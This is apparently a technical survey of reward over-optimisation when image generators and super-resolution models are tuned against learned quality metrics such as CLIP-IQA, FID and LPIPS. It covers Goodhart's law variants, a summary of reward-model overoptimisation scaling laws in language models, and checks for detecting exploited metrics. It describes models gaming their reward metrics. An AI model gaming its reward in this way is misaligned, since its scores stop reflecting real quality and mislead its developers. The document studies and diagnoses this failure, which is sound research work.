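LPIPS is part of the training objective in the last two rows, so its recovery there is expected. MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE, three no-reference metrics outside the objective, also improved for both models on the same test photographs. Twenty volunteers preferred the fully restrained method to DiT4SR for realism in 95.2% of comparisons and for fidelity in 75.2%. They judged fidelity against the low-resolution input, without seeing the true image.

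Fan and colleagues also limit the reward itself. On pairs with a true image $x$, their loss for an output $\hat x$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; r(x) - r(\hat x)\big)$$

where $r$ is CLIP-IQA. If the true image scores 0.60, an output at 0.55 has a loss of 0.05, while outputs at 0.60 and 0.70 both have a loss of zero. The model has no reason to score higher than the real photograph, which removes the incentive for the most extreme outputs. The cap works only where a true image exists. It also leaves open how the model reaches 0.60.

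A drift penalty can be used with any data because it needs only the base model. *Persistent Robot World Models* reports that adding one improved five of its six scores, though LPIPS on the outside cameras moved only from 0.1163 to 0.1162. Liang and colleagues are more sceptical. In their text-to-image runs, the penalty slowed the rise of the reward, but at the same reward, penalised and unpenalised runs produced pictures with similar faults.

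The simplified objective multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, so if a faulty picture has a higher reward $R$ than a good one, training shifts probability towards the faulty one at every penalty weight $\beta$. The penalty does protect against faults with a tiny base probability, and it gives more time to notice the others.

Adding rewards had a similar limit in Liang and colleagues' experiments. It delayed the faults and made them milder, but they came back with long enough training, so the researchers still recommend stopping early. The reward curve doesn't show when to stop, so people have to check held-out metrics and look at the pictures regularly.

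Sometimes it is better not to tune on a reward at all. The final version of *Helios* (2026), a model for generating long videos, does not use reinforcement learning, which had made its results worse. The untuned model therefore belongs in every comparison of rewards, since it may be the best choice.

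## Telling a trade-off from an exploited metric

The reward curve rises whether tuning improves the pictures or only the score. To find out which, a developer has to take other measurements during the same run and look at the pictures.

1. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals, with the base model as step 0.
2. Generate outputs from every checkpoint for the same test inputs and with the same random seeds, so that the pictures differ only because of the training.
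3. Score the outputs on the reward metric and on several held-out metrics. Include at least one that estimates the same quality as the reward metric by a different method.
4. Plot each score's change from the base model against training steps, with the sign flipped where lower is better.
5. Put samples from several checkpoints side by side, including the base model, the last checkpoint and the one where the held-out scores peak.

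While the reward metric improves, the held-out metrics can do three things.

| Held-out metrics | Likely explanation | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All improve clearly | General improvement | The metrics may share a weakness |
| Improve, but much less | Specialisation | The reward metric may overstate the gain |
| Get worse | A real trade-off or an exploited metric | The scores alone can't decide between the two |

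If the reward metric gets worse as well, the problem lies in the training and not in the metric.

If the developer stops the run where a held-out metric peaks, the final judgement needs a different metric.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several existing methods. They also scored the results on PickScore and ImageReward, two other networks that predict human preferences. Two of the methods gave very different results on one set of prompts:

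| Method | HPSv2 (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |

ReFL raised the reward and both held-out scores, PickScore and ImageReward. AlignProp raised the reward only an eighth as much but lowered PickScore, so held-out scores can fall even when the gain in reward is small. Kim and Sim describe the AlignProp result as mild reward hacking, a common name for exploiting a metric. But AlignProp also raised ImageReward, and with the two held-out scores moving in opposite directions, these scores alone don't justify the term.

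### When held-out scores fall

A fall in PSNR after tuning on LPIPS does not by itself show that the model has exploited LPIPS, because LPIPS is not a proxy for pixel accuracy.

The most direct evidence comes from viewers who compare checkpoints without knowing which is which. If LPIPS improves and viewers find the later pictures closer to the originals, the model has traded PSNR for a real improvement. If they see no difference or prefer the earlier pictures, the extra training has improved only the LPIPS score.

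An easier check is to use a second metric for the same quality that was not used in tuning. Suppose FID improves, but the Fréchet distance gets worse when it is computed on features from another network. Both versions are meant to measure how close the generated images are to real ones, so the disagreement is harder to explain as a trade-off between two qualities.

Finding a model with the same reward score and better held-out scores also rules out a real trade-off, in which no reachable model has both. When Kim and Sim added their own modification to AlignProp, HPSv2 rose to 32.02, PickScore to 21.53 and ImageReward to 0.528, so the earlier fall in PickScore was avoidable.

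Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, made this comparison at nearly equal rewards. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score with several methods, until each had raised the score from 5.51 to close to 6.0. They then compared the tuned models on twelve other metrics, ten of which they also report for the base model. DDPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, made all ten worse. NIQE, for example, where lower is better, rose from 4.13 to 6.97.

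Their own method applies the aesthetic reward only in the middle of the denoising process and keeps the final part close to the base model's output. It reached an aesthetic score of 5.97 and a NIQE of 4.27, and it beat the base model on six of the ten metrics. Most of DDPO's losses were therefore not necessary for a higher aesthetic score. Such a comparison rules out a forced trade-off, but it doesn't prove that the metric was exploited, because clumsy training can also cause avoidable losses.

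Yan and colleagues also plotted held-out metrics against the reward instead of training steps, which is useful for comparing methods that learn at different speeds. Their method did well on the held-out metrics at aesthetic scores below about 7, but those metrics got slightly worse late in training.

A further check is to search for damage that improves the score. If visible damage does so, the metric is exploitable, although the tuned model may not have found that weakness. Kim and Sim search in the opposite direction, for the tiny change to an image that lowers its reward most. With $r$ for the reward and $\rho$ for the largest change allowed, they define the sharpness of the reward as

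$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \Big]$$

A large $S$ means the high scores depend on details that a tiny change can undo. During one tuning run, $S$ correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence, since any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, but a rising $S$ is a warning that takes little compute to obtain. The modified method trains the model on the lowered reward, along with a similar worst-case change to the model's parameters.

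### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law help to identify what went wrong, because each calls for a different response.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the true quality plus some error, and selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. A picture whose score is $t$ above average then has an expected quality of

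$$t\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

above average. If the two standard deviations are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. Someone who generates 100 pictures and keeps the one with the best CLIP-IQA score will usually get a good picture, but not as good as its score suggests. Quality still rises in this model, only by less than the score. A fresh measurement on another metric gives a fairer estimate.

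Extremal Goodhart occurs when tuning leads the model to produce pictures unlike those used to test the metric. For example, slight sharpening improves many soft photographs, but strong sharpening puts bright halos along the edges. A metric fitted to ordinary photographs, where sharper is often better, may still reward the oversharpened pictures. The remedy is to stop tuning earlier or to keep the model closer to the base model.

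A metric can also reward something that accompanies quality without causing it, which is called causal Goodhart. For example, an aesthetic score might be fitted to ratings from a photography website where skilled photographers often shoot at sunset. Sunset light would then predict a high rating, partly because of the photographers' skill. A generator that gave every scene an orange sky would score higher without composing its pictures any better. Fixing this would require ratings of scenes that differ only in the light, rather than more ratings of the same kind.

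Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. If a competition ranks entries by MUSIQ, a team has a reason to sharpen its images before submitting them, even if it knows viewers will like them less. The organisers can respond by keeping the metric secret or by asking people to judge the finalists.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with rival aims, and a generator in training has none. When it learns to produce a strange pattern that scores well, extremal Goodhart is the better description, even though the pattern may resemble the adversarial examples that researchers design to fool image classifiers.

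### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurement of a score diverging from the underlying quality comes from language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023). Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

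They measured the distance travelled from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The formula on the left is for best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The one on the right is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the gain in gold score from best-of-$n$ peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 10.

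A drift penalty raised the language model's proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve its gold score. Liang and colleagues later found something similar about penalties in image tuning.

The coefficients come from one family of text models, and the gold score is itself a model's output, so they aren't a reliable basis for predicting where an image generator will peak. The shape of the curve still suggests that comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss the peak. A run that ends slightly above the base model may have been much better halfway through.

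### Making FID trainable

FID provides a well-documented case of a metric whose scores became better than those of real photographs. It is based on the Fréchet distance. To calculate it, a network turns each image in a real set and a generated set into a list of features. With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the real features, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for those of the generated ones, the distance is

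$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones have 11 and 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

The distance depends only on the means and covariances of the two sets. Suppose the real images' values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A generated set in which half the images have the value 7 and half have 13 has the same mean and standard deviation, so its distance from the real set is zero, even if most real images lie close to 10 and none of the generated ones do.

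FID is this distance calculated with 2,048 features from Inception-v3, an image classifier. It is hard to train on directly because a reliable covariance for that many features requires tens of thousands of images, while a training batch has about a thousand at most. Backpropagating through 50,000 images at every step would take far too much computation.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this with a method called FD-loss, which separates the images used to estimate the distance from those used to correct the model. In one version, a queue stores the features of the last 50,000 generated images. Each step adds a new batch of 1,024, drops the oldest and calculates the distance for the whole queue, but works out corrections only for the new images. The default version replaces the queue with running averages:

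$$\mu_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\mu_g + 0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}} \qquad M_g \leftarrow 0.999\,M_g + 0.001\,M_{\text{batch}} \qquad \Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g\mu_g^{\top}$$

Here $M$ is the average product of each pair of features. The real images enter only through a mean and a covariance that the researchers calculate once, beforehand.

pMF-B is a model with 118 million parameters that generates an image in one step. Tuning it with the batch alone worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. Using the queue of 50,000 lowered FID to 0.89, and using the running averages lowered it to 0.81. Larger generators reached 0.72.

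The validation images, which are real photographs that the researchers kept out of the reference set, have an FID of 1.68. By this metric, the generated pictures resemble the reference photographs more closely than these real photographs do.

Yang and colleagues tested a similar claim with 17 people, who cast 2,929 votes between grids of nine pictures of the same kind of object. The voters preferred the tuned models to their base models in all three families of generator, but they preferred real photographs to the best tuned model, which had an FID of 0.77. That model had a better FID than the photographs, so a better FID no longer meant a better picture at this level. Tuning still improved the pictures, although these models used features from two other networks as well as Inception's.

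### The same distance in six feature spaces

To look beyond Inception, Yang and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance with six networks. The raw distances have very different sizes. Validation images score 0.04 with MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and 56.87 with ConvNeXt, a more modern relative of Inception. So they divide by the validation images' distance. For a network $\phi$, generated images $G$, training images $T$ and validation images $V$,

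$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDr}^6(G) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_k}(G)$$

Validation images have a ratio of exactly 1, and lower is better. The other three networks are DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The table gives the ratios for pMF-B, with the best in each column in bold.

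| Tuned on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | **0.34** | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
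| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | **9.81** | **4.20** |

Tuning on Inception improved all six ratios, but unevenly. The Inception ratio fell by 76%, the SigLIP ratio by 16% and the CLIP ratio by 10%. These figures look like specialisation, and there is no sign in that row that tuning on FID had made the pictures worse.

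Tuning on SigLIP more than doubled the Inception ratio and worsened FID from 3.31 to 7.71. Yang and colleagues still judge this model's samples, which have better-formed objects, superior to those of the Inception-tuned model, whose FID is 0.81. If they are right, a developer using FID as the held-out metric would have wrongly suspected an exploited reward.

The claim that the better-looking model has the worse FID depends on the published samples and the six-network average, because the vote did not include either model. The average is better for the SigLIP-tuned model (5.85 against 10.81), but it includes SigLIP's own ratio, which accounts for more than half of that model's improvement over the base model. Each model does better on two of the four networks that neither was tuned on. The Inception-tuned model is better on ConvNeXt and slightly better on MAE, and the SigLIP-tuned model is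 much better on DINOv2 and CLIP. The samples may well support the claim, but the numbers are inconclusive.

The six networks also influence the average unequally. SigLIP and CLIP account for two-thirds of the base model's average of 13.70. Halving the model's Inception ratio would lower the average by 0.17, while cutting its SigLIP ratio by only 10% would lower it by 0.52.

A network left out of the loss can still share Inception's weakness. Tuning did not use ConvNeXt, but the model that lost to real photographs in the vote had a ConvNeXt ratio of 0.57, meaning that its pictures were closer to the training images than real photographs are, as measured by ConvNeXt. The model's average ratio across six networks was 1.89, which is consistent with the vote. Yang and colleagues present this average as more robust than FID, but not as a replacement for human judgement.

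They also deliberately over-optimised Inception-based scores, including the Inception score, which is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the set covers many classes. With a learning rate 100 times the usual one, pMF-B reached an Inception score of 660, compared with 255 for the base model and 232 for real photographs. Its FID was 2.09, still better than the base model's 3.31. But the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-network average rose from 13.70 to 50.66. Judging by the samples, the training had almost certainly exploited the metrics.

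### What happens later in a run

The stress test used an extreme setting. Later, in *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported the problem in FD-loss training that used only Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the JiT-B generator's Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. They call this Fréchet hacking.

Comparing the checkpoints at training steps 50,000 and 75,000 is more informative than comparing with the base model, because the model was already a one-step generator at both. The base JiT-B needs 50 denoising steps per image, and tuning with FD-loss cuts this to one. In Yang and colleagues' results, tuning JiT-B on Inception improved FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened the six-network average from 15.65 to 22.48. Some of that worsening may come from the cut in denoising steps, which can't explain a change between the two later checkpoints.

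Gao and colleagues also froze the generator, pMF-B, and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID as much as possible when added to every picture. The noise was plainly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Adding the same noise to every picture probably did not improve their real quality, so the experiment shows that FID can be exploited, but not that FD-loss training produces the same noise.

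The two results and the published samples, which have visible artefacts after FD-loss training, are good evidence that the metric was exploited in the later part of the JiT-B run. The evidence is incomplete because no one asked viewers to compare the two checkpoints. The 8.5% change in one held-out ratio could be partly chance, since the figures come from a single run.

Longer training does not always have this effect either. Yang and colleagues report runs of 50 and 100 passes, where a pass is 1,250 steps in Gao and colleagues' setup. For pMF-B tuned on Inception, doubling the length improved FID from 0.81 to 0.77 and the six-network average from 10.81 to 10.66. For JiT-L, a larger relative of JiT-B, FID improved from 0.77 to 0.73 and the average from 12.86 to 12.75. These were separate runs, and an average can improve while one network's ratio gets worse, but the results show no general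 collapse.

Yang and colleagues compare tuned models with base models, find that tuning helps, and conclude that developers should train and judge with several networks. Gao and colleagues look at what happens once the easy gains are over. They argue that any fixed set of networks, however large, leaves some errors unpenalised, and that long training will leave those errors in place or make them worse. Both conclusions can be true of the same run, because quality on the over-optimisation curve first rises and then falls.

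### A network that changes with the generator

Gao and colleagues' remedy, AdvFD, adds a network that keeps learning. Training alternates between changing the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, in both the fixed networks and the learning network, and changing the learning network's features to increase that distance while the generator stays fixed. If the generator starts producing a flaw that the current features miss, the network can learn features that reveal it.

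The learning network could inflate the distance by making all its features larger, since multiplying them by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening, which shifts and rescales the features so that those of real images have mean zero, variance of about one and almost no correlation with each other. Without whitening, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

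The table compares methods on JiT-B. All of them include FD-loss on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, and the last column averages the ratios for the other three networks. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | FID | Average of six | Average of three held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss with an extra fixed network | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
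| AdvFD | **0.79** | **3.92** | **6.03** |

The run with longer training used the same total computing time as AdvFD, so extra computation does not explain AdvFD's gain. Its FID got worse along with everything else, which is a sign of failing training rather than an exploited metric. Adding the extra network also made the results worse when it was fixed, but improved them when it could learn. That network began as a copy of Inception, whose weakness the noise test had exposed. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from keeping the features fixed.

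AdvFD beat FD-loss on FID and the six-network average for all six generators tested. It also improved the held-out average for five of them, but left it at 4.49 for pMF-B. The gains on pMF were generally small. On the largest pMF model, the held-out average fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

The baseline already used three networks, so the experiment doesn't show that AdvFD would have stopped the decline in the Inception-only run. The held-out scores are all Fréchet distances, which compare only means and covariances. Gao and colleagues report no human comparison, and although the learning network removes the fixed target, its distance is still a proxy for what viewers would say. Their tests cover only 256 by 256 pixel images from the ImageNet classes. Training also takes more computation, although generating an image afterwards does not.

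### No-reference metrics and sharpness

A no-reference metric is easier to exploit in one respect, since there is no true image to limit what the model may add. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tuned three models for enlarging photographs (DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR) with CLIP-IQA as the reward and tested each on four sets of photographs. CLIP-IQA improved in all twelve cases, while all 42 of the other scores they report got worse.

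Their alternative reward, FinPercep-RM, also estimates where the image is damaged. The scores for DiT4SR on one of the four sets were as follows.

| Metric | Base model | Tuned on CLIP-IQA | Tuned on FinPercep-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA ↑ | 0.550 | 0.596 | **0.598** |
| LPIPS ↓ | 0.319 | 0.332 | **0.302** |
| MUSIQ ↑ | 68.07 | 66.79 | **70.89** |
| MANIQA ↑ | 0.661 | 0.642 | **0.678** |
| LIQE ↑ | 3.977 | 3.856 | **4.289** |

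The last two columns have almost the same CLIP-IQA score, but the FinPercep-RM model is better on every other metric. A CLIP-IQA score of 0.6 was therefore possible without the losses on the other metrics. In five of the twelve cases, including this one, the FinPercep-RM model also scored higher on CLIP-IQA, so tuning on CLIP-IQA had not reached the highest score available.

The CLIP-IQA-tuned pictures that Liu and colleagues show have local artefacts and a painted look. Together with the scores, these features suggest that the tuning exploited the metric. But the 42 declines come from three tuned models, so they are not fully independent, and many are quite small. The paper's user study also did not include pictures from the CLIP-IQA-tuned models.

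The choice of training method made little difference. On another of the four sets, GRPO raised DiT4SR's CLIP-IQA from 0.578 to 0.589 but lowered its MANIQA from 0.632 to 0.602. ReFL, which passes the reward's gradient back through the generator, lowered MANIQA only to 0.615. GRPO learns from pictures that the model already produces, but this did not prevent the drop in MANIQA here.

FinPercep-RM adds to CLIP-IQA a second part that predicts a map of local damage and uses it to adjust the overall score. To train it, Liu and colleagues pasted regions from artificially enlarged pictures into the original photographs 30,000 times, so they knew where the damage was. They trained the reward to rank the original first, the mixed picture second and the fully enlarged one last. This assumes that the original always looks best, although raters in other work often preferred enhanced versions. The full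 reward also made training unstable, so tuning begins with CLIP-IQA alone and adds the damage map in stages.

CLIP-IQA and similar metrics can also be exploited more simply, without any training. Unsharp masking, a standard photo-editing tool, exaggerates edges and fine texture by subtracting a blurred copy of an image from the original and adding the difference back. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that it can raise no-reference scores. The choice of whether to smooth an image before shrinking it can also raise them. In their examples, over-sharpened images that look unnatural often get high scores on MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA. These metrics can also penalize intended blur, such as a soft background behind a portrait.

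Hu and colleagues argue from chosen examples, which prove that the weakness exists but not how often it misleads. The weakness matters for the training-curve test because MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA scores can all rise when a model merely learns to sharpen its images. A developer who tuned on one of these metrics and held out the other two would then see all three curves improve.

A simple control is to sharpen the base model's outputs at several strengths and score them on the same metrics. If tuning raises the scores no more than sharpening does, the scores are not evidence that the model has learned anything more useful than sharpening. A larger gain is more encouraging, but the developer should still compare the tuned and sharpened pictures by eye.

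## Choosing the metrics to judge by

A held-out metric is useful only if its score can fall when the reward metric is wrong. The first step in choosing metrics is therefore to exclude those that can share the reward metric's errors. For example, MUSIQ is a poor choice for evaluating a model tuned on CLIP-IQA, because sharpening can raise both scores.

### The reward metric and its relatives

The first metric to exclude is the one used as the reward, since a rise in its score shows only that the training worked. If the reward is a sum of several metrics, the same applies to each of them. Tuning a model on LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR together therefore rules out the most common full-reference metrics for judging it.

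Metrics closely related to the reward metric should count for less. MAE, MSE and PSNR all compare pixels, so a better PSNR adds little to what a developer already knows about a model tuned on MAE. LPIPS and DISTS can both use features from the VGG network, in which case neither will detect a flaw that those features miss. Computing LPIPS with AlexNet instead reduces the overlap a little, but both versions of LPIPS have weights fitted to the same human judgments.

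A learned metric can also be related to the metrics that supplied its training labels. *OARS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COMPASS, a reward for models that enlarge photographs. Its faithfulness labels come from DISTS, and its quality labels start from the scores of Q-Insight, a no-reference metric. On one set of photographs, tuning on COMPASS raised Q-Insight from 3.545 to 3.701 and MUSIQ from 68.57 to 71.41. The MUSIQ gain is better evidence of improved quality because MUSIQ was not used directly to make the labels.

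### Testing whether two metrics are independent

Knowing how two metrics work only suggests whether they are related. Comparing their scores can test this, but standard sets of damaged photographs are unsuitable because they include severe damage, and any two working metrics will rank a ruined picture below a clean one.

Suppose each metric's score is the true quality plus an error. Let $\sigma_q$ be the spread of quality across the pictures or models compared, $\sigma_e$ the spread of each metric's error, and $c$ the covariance of the two errors. The correlation between the metrics is then

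$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + c}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the metrics' errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e = 3$ and quality across a benchmark has standard deviation $\sigma_q = 10$, two metrics with unrelated errors correlate at 0.92 and two that share half their error variance correlate at 0.96. That difference is easy to miss. Among tuned versions of one model, $\sigma_q$ might be only 1. The correlations are then 0.10 and 0.55, and the shared error is obvious.

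The test therefore uses changes in score between models:

1. Take the base model and several tuned versions, with different rewards, settings or random seeds.
2. Score them all on the same inputs, and subtract the base model's score from each result. Flip the sign where lower is better.
3. Correlate the changes on one metric with the changes on the other, across the tuned versions.

Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues tuned SwinIR, a network that enlarges photographs, with MUSIQ as part of the loss. They chose NIMA and Q-Align, two other no-reference metrics, as their main metrics for judging the results because these did best on the picture pairs that MUSIQ ranked wrongly. The table uses their published scores to show how six versions changed from the starting model, with positive numbers meaning improvement throughout. The last row gives correlations calculated from these changes.

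| Quality term in the loss | MUSIQ | Q-Align | NIMA | LPIPS | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ, main settings | +3.31 | +0.14 | +0.10 | 0.000 | −0.29 |
| MUSIQ, other settings | +1.99 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.003 | −0.13 |
| MUSIQ and an adversarial term | +2.98 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.001 | −0.27 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ, another no-reference metric | +0.90 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.003 | −0.01 |
| Adversarial term, twice the usual weight | +0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.002 | −0.05 |
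| Adversarial term, five times the usual weight | +0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.005 | −0.10 |
| **Correlation with MUSIQ** | | **0.997** | **0.99** | **0.48** | **−0.90** |

Q-Align and NIMA rose almost in proportion to MUSIQ, even though the researchers had picked them to catch its mistakes. For a second network, Real-ESRGAN, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.98. Tuning on MUSIQ may have improved the pictures and so raised all three scores, or the three metrics may share a weakness, such as a bias toward sharpness. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, Q-Align and NIMA add much less evidence to MUSIQ's scores than two independent metrics would. The exact figures matter less than the pattern because there are only six versions, three of them tuned on MUSIQ.

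LPIPS moved more freely, with a correlation of 0.48 here and about zero for Real-ESRGAN, so it could have contradicted MUSIQ.

Even several independent metrics support only a limited conclusion. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) redesigned several methods for tuning image generators so that the reward rises faster. Their results on extra metrics suggest that the faster rise did not come from more reward hacking, but they add that this does not show their methods resist a badly chosen reward.

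### Agreement with people on the right kind of picture

A judging metric also has to agree with people's judgments on images like the ones it will score. Independence from the reward is not enough, since a random number would also be independent.

Zhao and colleagues tested metrics on SRIQA-Bench, which contains 100 low-resolution photographs, enlargements of each by several models, and people's preferences between pairs of enlargements. A metric's accuracy is the percentage of pairs it ranks as people did. Random guessing would score 50% if the benchmark has no ties, though Zhao and colleagues don't discuss ties.

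The table separates two kinds of model. Regression models predict a single image as close as possible to the truth. Generative models, which include adversarial networks and diffusion models, invent plausible detail.

| Metric | Uses the true image | Two regression outputs | Two generative outputs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | yes | 80.7 | 41.7 | 34.7 |
| SSIM | yes | 83.0 | 45.3 | 37.4 |
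| LPIPS | yes | 84.7 | 63.8 | 72.2 |
| DISTS | yes | 86.0 | 63.9 | 71.4 |
| A-FINE | yes | 83.3 | **78.9** | 82.4 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | no | 80.3 | 72.5 | 79.5 |
| Q-Insight | no | **88.0** | 71.0 | 78.8 |
| COMPASS | no | 85.0 | 78.3 | **83.1** |

On regression outputs, PSNR is nearly as good as LPIPS. On generative outputs, PSNR and SSIM perform worse than chance, and LPIPS's score drops by 21 points.

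PSNR is less accurate over all pairs than on pairs of regression outputs or pairs of generative outputs, so it must be even less accurate on mixed pairs, which have one of each. The benchmark has 5,500 comparisons, or 55 per photograph, which is the number of pairs among eleven outputs. The percentages fit three regression outputs and eight generative ones. If that is the split, PSNR agreed with people on only about 21% of the mixed pairs, while LPIPS agreed on about 80%. LPIPS usually matches people's choices between a smooth picture and a detailed one, but is much less reliable when both are detailed.

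Hu and colleagues found the same weakness on the benchmark's pictures. LPIPS ranked adversarial networks above newer diffusion models, although they judged that the diffusion models produced clearer buildings, more natural faces and more realistic fur. They attribute the ranking to LPIPS responding to fine detail whether or not the detail makes sense. Their judgment rests on a few examples, but the 63.8% accuracy on generative pairs also suggests this weakness.

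The top results in the table call for some caution. COMPASS is Zhao and colleagues' own metric, and it leads A-FINE by only 0.7 points overall. The researchers who built SRIQA-Bench also designed A-FINE and the collection of preferences that helped produce COMPASS's labels. Both metrics may therefore do better on SRIQA-Bench than they would on an unrelated benchmark.

Su, Rocafort and colleagues found an even larger reversal in *Rethinking Image Evaluation in Super-Resolution*. On two collections of outputs from older enlarging methods, SSIM's ranking of the versions of each picture correlated with people's ratings at 0.95 and 0.93. On four test sets enlarged by seven newer models, the correlation was between −0.35 and −0.22. A metric that agrees with people on older outputs therefore can't be assumed to agree with them on newer ones. Ding and colleagues found that LPIPS and DISTS agreed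 best with viewers, but they also used networks that give one fixed output per input, so their finding may not apply to a diffusion model.

Su and colleagues asked viewers which of two pictures had better quality, without naming either as the true image. So a negative correlation between PSNR and the viewers' answers does not mean that PSNR fails to measure closeness to the true image.

Results also vary with the scene. When Hu and colleagues compared the diffusion model SUPIR with the regression model HAT, people preferred SUPIR in 83.5% of all comparisons but preferred HAT in 77.7% of those involving hand-drawn pictures. A developer who works on cartoons would draw the wrong conclusion from the overall figure.

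A report should give the version of a learned metric as well as its name, because versions trained on different data can give different results. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues tested TOPIQ on 1,212 pairs of enlarged photographs. It agreed with people 73.1% of the time when trained on one collection of rated images and 58.2% when trained on another.

Hu and colleagues argue for human judgement over metrics but grant that metrics are useful. Anyone can recompute a metric, so it allows comparisons across methods and years. Developers also need quick scores to choose between models, and human studies are slow, costly and hard to standardise. Of 26 restoration models from 2014 to 2025, 25 came with a PSNR score and only five with a user study. Accuracy also often matters more than visual appeal in medical imaging, remote sensing and world models for robots.

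### When the true image is flawed

Full-reference metrics count any difference from the reference image as error, even when the reference itself is flawed. Suppose a reference photograph contains noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. An output that shows the scene perfectly, without the noise, has an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of 34.2 dB. An output that also reproduces half of the noise at every pixel has an MSE of 6.25 and a PSNR of 40.2 dB, which is 6 dB better than the cleaner image.

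Su and colleagues found noise, blur and vague detail in the reference photographs of three common test sets. To see how much this mattered, they graded the references with KonIQ++, a no-reference metric, and removed up to 80% of the images, starting with the lowest-scoring. All seven models scored worse on PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, because sharp references are harder to match. The rankings also changed. SeeSR, a diffusion model, rose from sixth to second on LPIPS and from sixth to first on DISTS.

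Removing images at random did not produce the steady decline, and grading the references with MANIQA instead of KonIQ++ gave similar results. Selecting references with a no-reference metric may still favor the kind of image on which SeeSR does well. But SeeSR also produced most of the outputs that viewers liked best, which supports the rankings on the better references. Viewers preferred a model's output to the reference in a small share of the scenes in DIV2K, the cleanest set, and in more than half of those in Set5 and Set14, two small and much older sets.

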